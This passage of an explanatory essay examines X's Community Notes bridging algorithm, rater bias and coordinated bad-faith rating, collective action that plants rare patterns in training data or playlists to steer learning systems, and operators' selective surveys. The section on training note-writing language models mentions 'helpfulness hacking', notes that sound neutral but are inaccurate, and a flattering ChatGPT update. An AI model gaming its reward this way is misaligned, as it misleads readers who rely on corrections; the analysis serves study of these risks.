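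The model estimates every value from the ratings alone, without labels for who is on the left or the right. It scores "helpful" as 1, "somewhat helpful" as 0.5 and "not helpful" as 0, and fits the values so that its predictions come close to the actual ratings. A penalty discourages large values, and it is five times as heavy for the mean, leniency and helpfulness as for the positions. The model therefore attributes ratings to viewpoint as far as it can before attributing them to a note's helpfulness.

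Under its basic criterion, X publishes a note only if the note's helpfulness exceeds 0.4 and its position is within 0.5 of zero. In an invented example, the overall mean is 0.30 and every rater has a leniency of 0.05. Nine in ten raters are at position 0.8, and the rest are at −0.8.

| | Partisan note | Bridging note |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.13 | 0.42 |
| Position | 0.60 | 0.05 |
| Predicted rating from raters at 0.8 | 0.96 | 0.81 |
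| Predicted rating from raters at −0.8 | 0.00 | 0.73 |
| Average predicted rating | 0.86 | 0.80 |
| Meets the criterion? | No | Yes |

If every rating were either helpful or not helpful, the 84 per cent rule would publish the partisan note and reject the other. The new model does the opposite, because the partisan note's average was high because of who happened to rate it.

The formula works differently from the rule that chose Q. Suppose members of X are at 0.7 and members of Y at −0.7, leniency is zero and the overall mean is 0.10. With enough ratings to make the penalties negligible, an item's helpfulness is the average of its two group rates minus 0.10. That gives 0.40 for P, 0.45 for Q and 0.475 for R. R scores highest, as it did when the office averaged the group rates, and fails only because its position, −0.54, is past the cutoff. If the groups were at 0.8 and −0.8, R's position would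 be about −0.47 and it would pass. How much disagreement the system allows therefore depends on a cutoff that somebody chose.

The model also excludes some raters. In the 2022 version, it ran once to give notes provisional labels, then dropped raters who had matched those labels less than 66 per cent of the time, along with people whose own notes did badly. These filters removed about half of all raters and ratings before the final run. They are meant to keep out careless or malicious raters, but they can also remove careful raters who often disagree with the outcome.

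X's current system includes additional models and checks, and the company keeps changing it. In November 2025, after criticism that notes appeared too slowly, X announced a pilot of a new way to combine scores, according to a public comment published by the Oversight Board (2025), which reviews Meta's moderation decisions.

### The case for bridging

Bridging-based ranking means any ranking rule that rewards approval from people who usually disagree. Its supporters argue that ranking by engagement rewards posts that please one side and anger the other, while bridging encourages people to write things both sides can accept. There is also a practical argument for using it on corrections, since a note that only one side trusts is unlikely to inform the other.

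Wojcik and colleagues, who all worked at Twitter, tested this by surveying Twitter users who were not taking part in Birdwatch. Some saw a potentially misleading tweet with a note, and others saw the tweet alone. In December 2021, people who saw notes chosen by this type of model were 41 per cent less likely to agree with the tweet's claim than those who saw no note. For notes chosen by the older 84 per cent rule, the figure was 22 per cent. Democrats and Republicans also both found the model's notes more helpful than the older rule's, by about three and ten percentage points respectively.

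Twitter used that survey to choose among several algorithms, so the winner's result may partly reflect luck. In a second survey in April 2022, the reduction was about 26 per cent, with no significant difference between Democrats and Republicans. In a separate test on the live platform, people who saw notes were 25 to 34 per cent less likely to like or retweet the posts. The notes still appealed more to Democrats, nearly 80 per cent of whom found them helpful, compared with only about half of Republicans.

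The argument applies only partly to culture. An event that 55 per cent of both groups approve of is a sensible one to feature for the city's birthday. But group Y can enjoy R without group X's approval, and a culture office that used bridging to choose its whole programme would probably offer very little experimental theatre.

### Accurate notes that never appear

Bridging can withhold a note that is true but unwelcome to one side. Raters in *Community Notes* judge whether a note is helpful, so a group that dislikes a fact can rate the note unhelpful. *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (Truong, Wu and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that 74 per cent of misleading posts with an accurate note written for them never displayed it. It also reports that X published only 8.3 per cent of the notes submitted between January 2021 and January 2025, with an average delay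 of 26 hours.

Those figures don't show how many notes failed because they were divisive, since many had too few ratings. The penalty on helpfulness is fixed for each note, while the evidence that can outweigh it grows with every rating, so a note with few ratings scores close to zero however good it is.

Truong and colleagues ran X's code on simulated ratings so that they could compare its estimates with the true values they had assigned to each note. When all 2,000 raters rated all 2,000 notes, the system withheld only 1.3 per cent of helpful notes. In larger simulations with ratings about as sparse as on X, it withheld more than 40 per cent under every condition they tested, and more than 80 per cent when raters differed greatly in leniency. The simulations assume that the model describes people correctly and don't involve any real facts. They suggest that sparse ratings alone, without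 any manipulation, can make the system withhold many notes that are helpful by its own standard.

The shortage of raters affects speakers of less common languages most. *Two Fault Lines* (Andreou and Sirivianos, 2026) found that X publishes 7.76 per cent of Greek-language notes, against 10.85 per cent of notes worldwide. With the number of ratings per note held constant, the Greek figure rose to 11.68 per cent, and only Hindi, among the languages compared, remained below the worldwide rate. The formula treats most small language communities much like large ones when their notes receive as many ratings.

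### Divisions the model leaves out

A bridging system can detect agreement only across the divisions its model represents. Twitter's developers modelled disagreement along a single dimension because a second one hardly improved predictions on their small dataset, though they expected to add more as the system grew. X still used one dimension in 2026.

Andreou and Sirivianos refitted the basic model with two dimensions, using 212.9 million ratings of 2.33 million notes by 1.07 million people. The first matched the political left-right divide. They interpret the second as trust in institutions such as health agencies, official statistics and mainstream news outlets. Adding the second dimension improved predictions of ratings the model hadn't seen, while adding a third helped little.

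Two conservatives, one who trusts public health agencies and one who doesn't, might both rate a note about vaccines helpful. They would be agreeing across a real divide, but the model places them at the same point on a single political line, so it treats them as two people who always agree.

Among notes with at least 100 ratings that barely divided raters politically, X published 71.5 per cent of those that also caused little disagreement between raters with high and low trust in institutions, but only 11.7 per cent of those that caused the most. The lower rate is partly defensible, because a note that splits raters by trust has not bridged that divide, and some of these notes may also have been less helpful. Their helpfulness scores were low whether the model accounted for political differences alone or for trust as well, so adding trust to the model would not by itself get them published.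 It would show that raters at one end of the trust scale found them helpful, which a model without trust records only as weak appeal.

The events app has the same weakness. If the office checked for agreement only between groups X and Y, it would keep featuring Q and never notice that hardly anyone in the outer districts wanted it. Dividing users in more ways makes this mistake less likely but adds more groups that can object. A note or event that satisfies left and right, trusting and distrustful, and rich and poor users will be either unusually good or unusually bland.

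### From a rating to a reward

So far, the combined ratings only decide which notes appear. They could also be used to train the system that writes the notes. *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (Li, De and colleagues, 2025) proposes that both people and large language models write notes, while only people rate them. Several of its authors work on Community Notes at X.

They call the training method reinforcement learning from community feedback. In ordinary reinforcement learning from human feedback, a small group of people typically compares pairs of answers, and a language model learns to produce the kind they prefer. The proposed version has four steps:

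1. Engineers train a reward model on past ratings to predict how different types of users would rate a new note.
2. The language model drafts a note, and the reward model predicts those users' ratings.
3. The bridging formula combines the predictions into an expected helpfulness score.
4. Training makes notes with high expected scores more likely.

The aggregation rule now affects what gets written as well as what gets published. A writer rewarded for total approvals would learn to produce notes like P, which please the larger group. Rewarding the expected helpfulness score would favour notes like R, which scored highest of the three in the earlier calculation, unless engineers also built the limit on a note's position into the reward. Whatever the formula leaves out, such as trust in institutions, would also be missing from the reward.

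Li and colleagues warn about "helpfulness hacking", in which a model learns to write notes that sound neutral and well sourced but aren't accurate. User ratings probably helped cause the flattering ChatGPT update, which is a reason to take this risk seriously. The model might also settle on one bland style that offends nobody. They suggest rewarding some novelty in wording and research, but that could bring in notes that are original and wrong. Too many machine-written notes could also exhaust the human raters or discourage people from writing. They report no results from a model trained this way.

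### AI-written notes in the field

X opened Community Notes to AI writers in 2025. Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, built an AI writer from existing models and ran it from November 2025 to January 2026. One model searched the web and X for evidence, and another decided whether a post needed a note and wrote it. They adjusted the instructions during development but didn't train either model on community ratings. The system wrote 1,614 notes on 1,597 posts. They compared these with 1,332 human notes on the same posts, using 108,169 ratings from 42,521 people.

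X published 13.07 per cent of the AI notes and 18.02 per cent of the human ones. But AI writers could respond only after enough users had flagged a post, so their notes usually came later and had a median of 22 ratings, compared with 51 for human notes. Li and Bakker therefore also compared individual ratings. On a scale from 0 to 1, politically neutral raters scored AI notes about 0.10 higher than human notes, and left-leaning raters favoured them by a similar amount. Among right-leaning raters, the estimated advantage was only about 0.01.

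The researchers also recalculated helpfulness using only people who had rated every note on a post. AI notes averaged 0.21 and human notes 0.18, a significant difference. By this measure, 2.40 per cent of AI notes and 1.89 per cent of human notes would have been published, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Raters praised the AI notes' sources more often, but they also said more often that a note wasn't needed, frequently because the AI had corrected a joke. The study covers only one AI writer, evaluated by its own developers, whereas a press report it cites attributed half of X's notes in May 2026 to eight bots.

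Ratings affected whether those AI notes appeared but didn't change their content. Since February 2026, X has also had Collaborative Notes, in which its language model, Grok, drafts a note, people rate it and suggest changes, and the model may write a new version. A suggestion can improve the note on one post, but it doesn't retrain the model, so the model can repeat the same mistake in a note on another post. If the culture office had a model write its 900 event descriptions, rewriting the one for a poetry reading would fix only that description, while retraining the model could change them all.

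De, Slaughter and colleagues (2026), in *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes*, analysed all 19,146 versions of collaborative notes on 10,600 posts up to 5 May 2026, with 211,850 ratings and suggestions. The final versions had higher helpfulness scores than the first drafts, and notes with more revisions improved more, although many got worse at some point in between. The extra revisions may not have caused the greater improvement, because notes that went through many versions may differ from the rest in other ways.

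Even so, only 1.8 per cent of collaborative notes reached helpful status, compared with 14.1 per cent of notes written by AI alone and 9.0 per cent written by people alone. Much of the gap may come from a lack of ratings. Collaborative notes had a median of five raters, AI notes twelve and human notes twenty-three. X treats each new version as a separate note, and only 40.9 per cent of those who rated a first version came back to rate the second. Collaborative notes also tended to cover posts that others had ignored, with no other note proposed for 76.5 per cent of the posts. The results therefore don't show that human suggestions make AI notes worse.

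AI notes did better than human notes in De and colleagues' comparison but worse in Li and Bakker's raw figures. The two studies cover different periods, and De and colleagues compared all AI and human notes written since February rather than notes on the same posts. Neither study tests a model retrained on community ratings, so the most important evidence for the 2025 proposal is still missing.

In Collaborative Notes, the bridging formula determines whether a note appears, but a language model selects which suggestions to include. De and colleagues found that new versions of notes incorporated 37.7 per cent of suggestions that criticised a source and 1.2 per cent of those that expressed a value judgement. Some contributors used the suggestion box to object to AI writing notes at all, and the model acted on 4 per cent of those objections.

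## How much can a small group of participants decide?

Each contributor to Community Notes can rate a given note only once, but some contributors rate thousands of notes and most rate very few. About 3 per cent of the notes that X published would not have qualified without the ten busiest of its 1.3 million raters, though the test behind that figure lacks an important comparison. In simulations, the system stops publishing helpful notes altogether when about one rater in eight acts in bad faith. Fans can promote a song with a much smaller share of users, because they only need to change a few recommendations. It can be hard to tell which of these efforts are cheating and which are ordinary organising.

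### A fifth of the raters, four-fifths of the ratings

Nudo, Nemmi and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperactive Minority Alters the Stability of Community Notes*, analysed the public record of Community Notes from January 2021 to December 2025, which holds some 184 million ratings. Twenty per cent of raters gave about 80 per cent of the ratings, or roughly 570 each, compared with about 35 each for the rest. The Gini coefficient, which measures unevenness, was 0.78 for the whole period. The imbalance persisted beyond the early days, with the coefficient rising from 0.69 in 2021 to 0.81 in 2023 and standing at 0.79 in both 2024 and 2025.

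A minority also writes most of the notes. *Timeliness, Consensus, and Composition of the Crowd* (2025) reports that the most active 10 per cent of contributors wrote 58 per cent of 1.8 million notes.

Some volunteers rate more notes than others because they have more spare time, not because anyone planned it. This would matter little if the busiest raters judged notes much as everyone else did. To find out whether they do, Nudo and colleagues analysed the 18 million ratings of notes on posts by accounts that other researchers had labelled as Republican or Democratic. They found that the busiest raters kept returning to the same accounts. They estimate that the number of different accounts a rater covers levels off at about 430, compared with 970 if raters chose at random.

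Nudo and colleagues also gave each person with at least 30 of these ratings a score from −1 (always favours Democrats) to 1 (always favours Republicans). If a note says a Democrat's post is misleading, rating it helpful counts as favouring Republicans, and rating it unhelpful counts as favouring Democrats. For notes on Republicans' posts, it is the other way round. Someone with 80 ratings that favour Republicans and 20 that favour Democrats scores 0.6.

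The average was −0.08, close to neutral. But the most active tenth of raters leaned noticeably towards the Republican side and formed two camps that were much further apart than those among less active raters. A measure of the gap between the camps rose from 2.80 in the least active tenth to 4.17 in the most active; any value above 2 indicates two distinct groups.

These scores probably overstate partisanship somewhat. A rater who mostly reads posts by Democrats, and honestly approves of accurate corrections to them, will look like a Republican. Scores based on only 30 ratings are also imprecise, which makes the two camps harder to tell apart among less active raters and makes the most active raters look more divided by comparison. Nudo and colleagues call the score a proxy for bias. Partisan raters also do less damage under the bridging formula than they would in a simple vote.

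### Without the ten busiest raters

Nudo and colleagues tested how much the results depend on these people by rerunning X's published code without any ratings from the ten most active raters. They repeated this with larger groups, up to the top 10,000. X normally stops recalculating a note's status after two weeks, so they disabled that limit.

When the researchers removed the top ten raters, 4,587 of 152,565 published notes no longer appeared under a post. Another 7,768 notes were no longer rated unhelpful, a status that hides a note unless a contributor chooses to open it. Removing the top 10,000 raters reduced the overlap between the old and new sets of unhelpful notes to 69 per cent. Those 10,000 are about 0.77 per cent of all raters, not about 0.007 per cent as the preprint states.

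Nudo and colleagues conclude that Community Notes gives substantial power to a small, polarised group. Their test, which deletes the ratings of the ten busiest raters, can't establish this because they don't report what happens when the same number of ratings is deleted at random. Those ten raters account for a great many ratings, and many notes have barely enough to meet the cutoff, so deleting any large batch would push some notes below it.

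Suppose the ten had given 500,000 ratings between them. If deleting 500,000 ratings at random also removed about 4,500 published notes, the problem would be that the system has too few ratings, and it would hardly matter who the ten were. If random deletion removed only 400, the ten would have much more influence than their number of ratings explains. Both results would be worrying, but they would call for different remedies.

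A group can also be necessary for a result without controlling it. When a motion passes by one vote, for example, removing any one supporter defeats it, but none of them could have passed it alone. The ten raters helped to get those 4,587 notes published, but so did many other people, whose ratings stayed in the data. The test also assumes that nobody else would have rated the notes if the ten had not. Since many good notes never appear for lack of ratings, a limit on ratings per person could reduce the influence of the busiest raters but also leave readers with fewer corrections.

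### When disagreeing has a price

Raters can also lose influence by holding back their own opinion. In September 2022 Twitter introduced Rating Impact, a score that goes up when a person's rating matches the note's eventual status and down when it doesn't. *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* (Mohammadi, Chinichian and colleagues, 2025) reports that new contributors need a score of 5 before they can write notes. This gives anyone who wants to write notes a reason to guess how others will rate.

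Alimohammadi, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing the Auditors*, describe this temptation with a simple formula:

rating = ρ × own opinion + (1 − ρ) × expected result

Here ρ is the weight a rater gives to their own opinion. Suppose a rater privately scores a note 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1 and expects it to end up at 0.8. With ρ at 0.6, their rating is 0.44. With ρ at 0.3, it is 0.62, which is closer to the expected result than to their own opinion. Alimohammadi and colleagues assume that ρ is lower for controversial notes, where people feel more pressure to go along with the expected result.

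If raters conform, the system's estimate of helpfulness provably settles on the wrong value for at least some notes, however many people rate them. Some members of the minority also appear to belong to the majority, so the minority looks smaller than it is. A bridging system is especially vulnerable to this error because it has to identify which raters usually disagree.

The researchers tested whether people really conformed by comparing ratings before and after 1 October 2022, shortly after the new score came in. They used X's model to place raters on its usual scale of viewpoints and called the larger side the majority.

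| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Raters on the minority side | 41.6% | 36.2% |
| Average distance of minority raters from the centre | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| Correlation between shared viewpoint and rating, among 1,202 people active in both periods | 0.79 | 0.53 |
| First notes eventually rated helpful, controversial topics | 6.1% | 12.6% |
| First notes eventually rated helpful, other topics | 6.2% | 19.9% |

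Minority raters moved towards the centre, and raters' viewpoints became less predictive of their ratings. Controversial notes fell behind other notes, and the share of minority raters' ratings that went to controversial notes fell by 7.5 percentage points relative to other raters.

All of this fits the theory, but other things changed too. Twitter relaxed its definition of a helpful note around the same time, which helps explain why the figures in the last two rows rose. It also opened the notes to all American users that October, shortly before the midterm elections. New readers, new topics and an easier standard could each have changed how people rated.

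Alimohammadi and colleagues tried to separate changes in behaviour from changes in who took part. People who had joined before October moved further towards the majority than people who joined in the following three months. However, both groups were subject to the new score throughout this comparison, so it doesn't show what raters would have done without the score. The researchers describe their comparison between topics as descriptive and say it doesn't identify the cause. Raters clearly had an incentive to conform and probably responded to it, but the size of the effect is uncertain.

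### Raters who act in bad faith

Everything described so far could happen among people who mean well. Truong and colleagues also used their simulations to test what happens when some raters set out to block good notes. These raters rate honestly when a note doesn't deserve publication, but swap "helpful" and "not helpful" when it does.

When about 12 per cent of raters misbehaved every time, each acting separately, the system broke down and published only unhelpful notes. When they misbehaved only about 70 per cent of the time, it took more than 20 per cent of all raters to cause the breakdown.

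The collapse is sudden because X's filter for unreliable raters compares their ratings with the outcome it is supposed to protect. While bad raters are few, the outcome is mostly right and the filter removes many of them. At about 12 per cent, they begin to change the outcome, so their ratings match it and the filter no longer removes them.

In another set of simulations, a coordinated group of bad raters attacked only the helpful notes from one side of the political divide. The attack had a visible effect once the group made up about 5 per cent of raters. At about 20 per cent, it blocked every helpful note from that side and barely affected the other side's notes. The share of all the targeted side's notes, helpful or not, that the system published fell from about 20 per cent to 1 per cent.

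These thresholds apply when honest raters are not polarised and do not prefer to rate notes from one side. When honest raters were polarised or selective about which side's notes they rated, a coordinated group had to make up between 5 and 19 per cent of the population to block nine in ten of the helpful notes it targeted.

Some of the assumptions make the attack look easier than it would be. In the simulation, bad raters always correctly identify which notes deserve publication, whereas real people would often get this wrong. On X, they would also need accounts at least six months old, with verified phone numbers. An attack by 12 per cent of 1.3 million raters would require coordinating 156,000 people.

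Other assumptions make manipulation look harder. Truong and colleagues picked bad raters at random from all raters and gave them no choice over which notes to rate, whereas an organiser would recruit the most active raters. If 3 per cent of raters were average members of the most active fifth, they would supply 12 per cent of all ratings. That could be enough if the share of ratings is what matters, which these simulations don't establish. A group that wants to suppress one particular note also doesn't need to disrupt the whole system. Many notes get so few ratings that a few dozen determined people could probably affect the result.

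### How a small group can teach a model

Organised groups may also have aims that many people would support, such as better pay for drivers or a hearing for unknown musicians. Hardt, Mazumdar and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic Collective Action in Machine Learning*, set out a theory of how such groups can influence a system that learns from their data. Members pool their data and follow shared instructions for changing it. The operator then trains its model on a mixture:

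P = αP* + (1 − α)P₀

P₀ is the data people would normally produce, P* is the data that members produce when they follow the plan, and α is the share of people who take part.

One plan for a small group is to plant a rare pattern in the training data and always pair it with the same outcome. Suppose the invented events app's training data contain 100,000 sessions. In 20 of them, a resident opened a chess listing on a Tuesday morning, and two of those residents then booked a choir concert. The choral society now asks 180 members to do both. The data then contain 200 sessions with the chess pattern, of which 182 end in a choir booking. A model that predicted a choir booking in 10 per cent of these cases will now predict one in 91 per cent, although the members supplied less than 0.2 per cent of the data.

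But few other residents ever look at chess on a Tuesday morning. If the society had picked a common pattern, such as opening any listing on a Friday evening, it would have reached far more people but barely changed the forecast. With 10,000 such sessions and 1,000 choir bookings already recorded, the 180 extra sessions would raise the booking rate from 10 per cent to 11.6 per cent.

A rare pattern is most useful to people who can show it themselves when they want the associated outcome. For example, freelancers could put an agreed signal in their CVs to influence how software classifies them. ELLIS Institute Tübingen's *Social Foundations of Computation* reports experiments with language models and freelancers' CVs in which success grew rapidly with the share of workers taking part. Hardt and colleagues conclude that very small groups can exert significant control over a learning algorithm.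 This control extends only to specific predictions.

A group's influence depends on its size and on how well its members follow the plan. *Statistical Collusion by Collectives on Learning Platforms* (2025) finds that the number of members matters as well as their share of users, so larger platforms may be more vulnerable. A share of 0.02 per cent is 200 people on a service with a million users, but only eight in the events app, which has 40,000. *Sync or Sink* (2025) finds that when members carry out the plan imperfectly, mistakes about the intended outcome are particularly damaging. An organiser may therefore gain more from training a small group well than from recruiting a larger one.

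### Fans who promote a song

Music fans face the harder version of the problem because they want to change what other people hear. *Algorithmic Collective Action in Recommender Systems* (Baumann and Mendler-Dünner, 2024) tested whether fans could do this by adding one new song to each of their own playlists. The researchers used a model that Deezer has deployed to suggest the next songs for a playlist, and trained it on a million playlists that American Spotify users made between 2010 and 2017.

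Where fans placed the song was crucial. The model learns which songs tend to follow which and recommends only those with the highest scores, so a song that just misses the cutoff gets no recommendations. If fans put their song in random places, each placement raises its score slightly in a different context, and the song rarely scores high enough to be recommended in any of them.

But nearly half the tracks in the data appear only once. When a fan puts the new song right after one of these tracks, the model has little other evidence about what should follow that track, so a single placement can be enough to get the song recommended. Larger groups did better by putting the song just before popular tracks, because they had enough playlists to compete with the existing evidence.

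Baumann and Mendler-Dünner report the effect as amplification, which is the share of other playlists that get the song as a recommendation divided by the share of playlists the fans control. Multiplying amplification by the fans' share gives the song's actual reach.

| Playlists fans control | Amplification after rare tracks | Reach after rare tracks | Reach with random placement |
|---|---|---|---|
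| 0.02% (about 200) | 22.8 | 0.46% | 0% |
| 0.1% (about 1,000) | 16.4 | 1.6% | 0.34% |
| 0.2% (about 2,000) | 10.7 | 2.1% | 0.86% |

In the best case, fans with 0.025 per cent of the playlists achieved an amplification of 25. The song was recommended about 40 times as often as an average song that was equally common in the training data, but it still reached only about 0.6 per cent of playlists. That could be a breakthrough for a new artist, though most listeners would never notice. Fans with 2 per cent of the playlists could reach about a fifth of the other playlists by using popular tracks, but they would need about 20,000 playlists to do so.

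Fans also have to know which tracks are rare. Baumann and Mendler-Dünner collected public play counts from Spotify in 2024 and used them to guess which tracks had been rare in the much older playlists. With these guesses, a group controlling 1 per cent of playlists achieved over 85 per cent of the effect it would have had with perfect information. A group controlling 0.1 per cent achieved about half.

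Every recommendation of the song displaces another song. The losses were spread across songs of all levels of popularity, and no artist seemed to suffer disproportionately. Even when fans controlled more than 3 per cent of the playlists, fewer than 15 per cent of the song's recommendations replaced something relevant to the listener. The recommendations the fans received stayed about as good as before.

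These side effects are small partly because only one group was using the method. If a thousand fan clubs used it, they might run out of obscure tracks and push out one another's songs. Research on rival groups has so far dealt mainly with classification. *Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives* (2025) shows that when several groups act, their success depends on their size and on whether they want the same outcome. In *A Statistical Framework for Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives* (2026), four groups of similar size attach different outcomes to the same patterns, and the average success the theory can guarantee drops to nearly zero. The groups might do better than the guarantee, and fan clubs could avoid some clashes by choosing different tracks.

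The playlist test used a real model but not a live service, so nobody at Deezer was trying to stop the fans, and no listeners decided whether to play the song. Baumann and Mendler-Dünner give the example of an artist whose streaming income would rise from $40, for 10,000 streams, to $1,000. This assumes streams rise in proportion to recommendations, which the test couldn't check.

### Fan clubs on live platforms

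Evidence from live platforms is less precise, but it shows that organised fans can lead companies to change their rankings. *Let's Influence Algorithms Together* (Xiao, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes two cases. In December 2020 the Chinese social network Weibo set up a separate trending list for entertainment, after fans had repeatedly pushed celebrities up the main list, displacing news. In 2023 the South Korean music service Melon stopped counting plays with the sound off, which K-pop fans had been using to raise their idols' positions. One estimate put the 2022 revenue from this practice at 33.2 million dollars.

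Xiao and colleagues spent two years observing 43 leading fans from twelve fan clubs in China and interviewed fifteen ordinary members. The leaders, whom they call core fans, ran clubs with more than 100,000 followers each. They formed theories about how a platform's algorithm worked, turned these into instructions and persuaded others to carry them out. Ordinary fans liked, commented and replayed as directed but had no say in the strategy.

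The economist Mancur Olson argued that large groups often fail to act together because each member can enjoy the benefits without doing any of the work. Fan clubs have leaders, a shared identity and daily tasks, which help them overcome this problem by keeping people involved. But this also means that a small group can decide what a much larger number of fans do. When a platform records a million fans supporting a song, that support may reflect a decision made by a few dozen people.

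Xiao and colleagues didn't measure how far any campaign moved a ranking, and they chose highly experienced organisers, so their work is weak evidence of how often such campaigns fail. Artists, gig workers and contract workers have organised too, and *AI Workers, Geopolitics, and Algorithmic Collective Action* (2025) points to a running list of such efforts that Sigg and colleagues maintain. The list is useful evidence that people try, but it can't provide a success rate unless it also includes attempts that went unnoticed.

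### Users who train their own feed

People also act strategically on their own, for instance by skipping or clicking to teach the system what they want. Baumann and Mendler-Dünner cite several works on this, including one by Cen and colleagues on users who adapt their behaviour to shape what they see later.

People who adjust their own recommendations can also change what others see, because a recommender usually learns from everyone at once. Suppose 1,000 residents see a musical in the events app and 300 are curious about it, but 200 of those 300 don't open the page because they don't want a month of musicals. The app records a click rate of 10 per cent instead of 30. Those 200 residents wanted the lower forecast, but a newcomer with no history will also see fewer musicals, because the app has only the average to use. Nobody organised the 200, and none of them meant to decide anything for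 the newcomer.

Their restraint also depends on what they believe about the app. Xiao and colleagues note that users' theories about algorithms are often inaccurate because platforms reveal so little. If the culture office announced that a single click has almost no effect, the 200 residents might start opening whatever made them curious. Clicks on musicals would triple without any change in the residents' taste, and the Monday retraining would count the extra clicks as a surge in demand.

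Asking people directly what they like would help an engineer allow for this. But a resident who avoids clicking on musicals to keep them off her list could exaggerate her answers for the same reason.

### Where organising becomes manipulation

The easy case is a shilling attack, in which someone creates fake profiles and ratings to promote an item. Baumann and Mendler-Dünner deliberately ruled this out. The fans they study are real users who change only their own playlists, and each playlist may differ from the original by at most one song.

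Real accounts aren't enough to make a campaign legitimate, though, since the bad raters in the simulations could all be genuine people with one account each. A better test is whether each response is true as the operator will reasonably interpret it. A muted play fails because the operator counts it as listening when nobody is listening, and calling a good note unhelpful also fails. A choir member who truthfully says she enjoyed a concert passes, even if the society's secretary reminded her to answer.

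The playlist method falls somewhere in between. The fans presumably want the song in their playlists, so including it is honest. Where they put it is less honest, because the model uses a song's position as evidence of which songs go well together, and the fans chose the position for its effect on the ranking. A listener who gets the song after an obscure folk track has some reason to feel misled, but the deception is minor compared with a fake account.

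Honest answers can still give a group too much influence. Suppose the culture office sends its survey to 2,000 people, 100 of whom belong to the choral society. All 100 reply, as do 285 of the other 1,900. The society makes up 5 per cent of the people surveyed but 26 per cent of the replies. It would be odd to punish people for answering a survey, so the office should correct the imbalance when it counts the answers.

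A group's other options matter as well. In the playlist data, the model gave 80 per cent of its recommendations to 10 per cent of artists. More than 28,000 artists have signed a campaign called "Justice at Spotify", part of a wider push for greater transparency and fairer pay. Baumann and Mendler-Dünner see collective action as a way for people with little influence over a platform to regain some control. This is a good argument for an unknown band whose songs the system never recommends, but a much weaker one for a star.

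Baumann and Mendler-Dünner acknowledge that popular artists could use the method to increase their lead, and that one person with many playlists could use it for private gain. The first risk seems serious, because the best-organised people in the fan clubs that Xiao and colleagues studied were promoting idols who already had enormous followings.

Weibo gave fans a separate list where they could keep competing without crowding out the news, whereas Melon stopped counting muted plays, which it considered false. Melon's rule is easier to apply, but it also discards the play of someone who muted a song to answer the phone.

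## What can the operator decide alone?

An operator can steer a feedback loop without faking answers, because it decides whom to ask, what to ask and what to do with the replies. It can do this alone, while fans and determined raters have to organise before they can shift a ranking. The operator usually also chooses the measure of success it reports, so a good score is weak evidence that users are getting what they want. Not every suspicion about an operator is correct, however. After TikTok's US business changed hands in January 2026, many users believed that the new owners were suppressing political videos. Independent tests have found no large-scale suppression, though they could have missed smaller effects.

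### Six decisions without a false answer

Suppose the city owns the arena, and the head of the culture office wants the hypothetical events app to fill it. She never changes or deletes a reply.

She first chooses whom to survey. Of the app's 40,000 users, 10,000 are regulars who go out every month, mostly to big shows, and 80 per cent of them are happy with the list. Only 40 per cent of the other 30,000 are. If she surveyed everyone, she would find 50 per cent satisfied, but by surveying only the regulars she finds 80 per cent. She can defend her choice by pointing out that regulars know the app best.

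She then words the question. Most residents would agree that the app should feature the city's biggest events, and most would also agree that small venues deserve a fair chance. If she asks only about big events, she gets a mandate for the arena from people who would have backed the bookshop just as readily. A vaguer question is even safer for her, because hardly anyone would vote against a "lively and varied" list. Zent and colleagues mention a similar criticism of AI developers' goals such as "helpful, honest, and harmless", which are said to be so abstract that nobody objects to them.

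Adjusting the survey's weight takes less effort. In the earlier example, the puppet show overtook the comedy night only when the survey had more than a quarter of the weight. The office can therefore set the weight to 0.24, advertise the survey's role, and keep the old order.

She influences the training data by choosing when to retrain the model. The arena's ice show runs in December and gets much better ratings than anything else there. If the office retrains the model in early January and then suspends retraining until autumn "to keep the list stable", the model may overestimate arena events all spring, even though every rating behind those forecasts is genuine.

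She can also choose which measures of success to put in the annual report. Suppose the office tracks ten, from yes answers to ticket sales, and the new list has had no effect on any of them. If each has a one in twenty chance of appearing to improve by luck, and they vary independently, the chance that at least one appears to improve is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 per cent.

If the answers still go against the arena, she can thank the residents and change nothing. They are unlikely to notice, because a list made without their feedback can look the same as one made by weighing it against other aims. *When 'For You' Isn't For You* (2026) cites reports from TikTok users that pressing "Not Interested" doesn't stop the feed from recommending more of the same. These reports are impressions, and a single user can't easily tell whether the button does nothing or only a little.

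An office with no interest in the arena could make all six choices to save time or money. Regulars are easier to reach, and suspending retraining frees an engineer for other work. The choices would tilt the list in the same direction whatever the motive.

### When people are consulted too late

Consultation can make these choices harder to challenge. "Participation-washing", a term associated with the sociologist Mona Sloane and her co-authors, means using the appearance of participation to make a project look more democratic than it is. Zent and colleagues apply it to projects that set out to give people power but end up only asking about their preferences. They blame practical pressures more than cynicism. Developers need systems that work for many groups and want to use the latest models, and they often have little control over whether participants benefit. Workshops also tend to take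 place away from where a community normally makes decisions, so it is unclear whom the participants represent.

Suppose the culture office signs a contract in January that gives the arena the top place on every list two days a week. In March it invites residents to a workshop, takes their advice on colours, categories and the survey question, and launches the app as "designed with residents". The slogan is accurate about those choices, but it also implies that the residents approved the contract, which nobody showed them. Anyone who complains about the arena's placement will hear that people like her helped design the app, so her case will be weaker than if the office had consulted nobody.

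One way to judge a consultation is to ask which decisions were still open when it began and whether any answer could have changed them. Asking residents only about colours is fine if the office says that everything else is settled. An office that hears a clear majority, decides otherwise and gives its reasons isn't participation-washing either, because nobody could mistake its decision for the residents'. The accusation is easy to overuse, since most projects consult people about something small, and a workshop that improved only the survey question was still useful.

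### Why a good score proves little

The case against relying on an operator's own figures has three premises:

1. The operator chooses the measure of success.
2. It trains or adjusts the system to raise that measure.
3. It reports success by the same measure.

A good score is therefore weak evidence that the system is aligned with its users.

The argument also needs the unstated premise that the score can rise without users being better off. Clicks and survey answers are only proxies for what users want on reflection. If a measure captured that exactly, training on it would be ideal.

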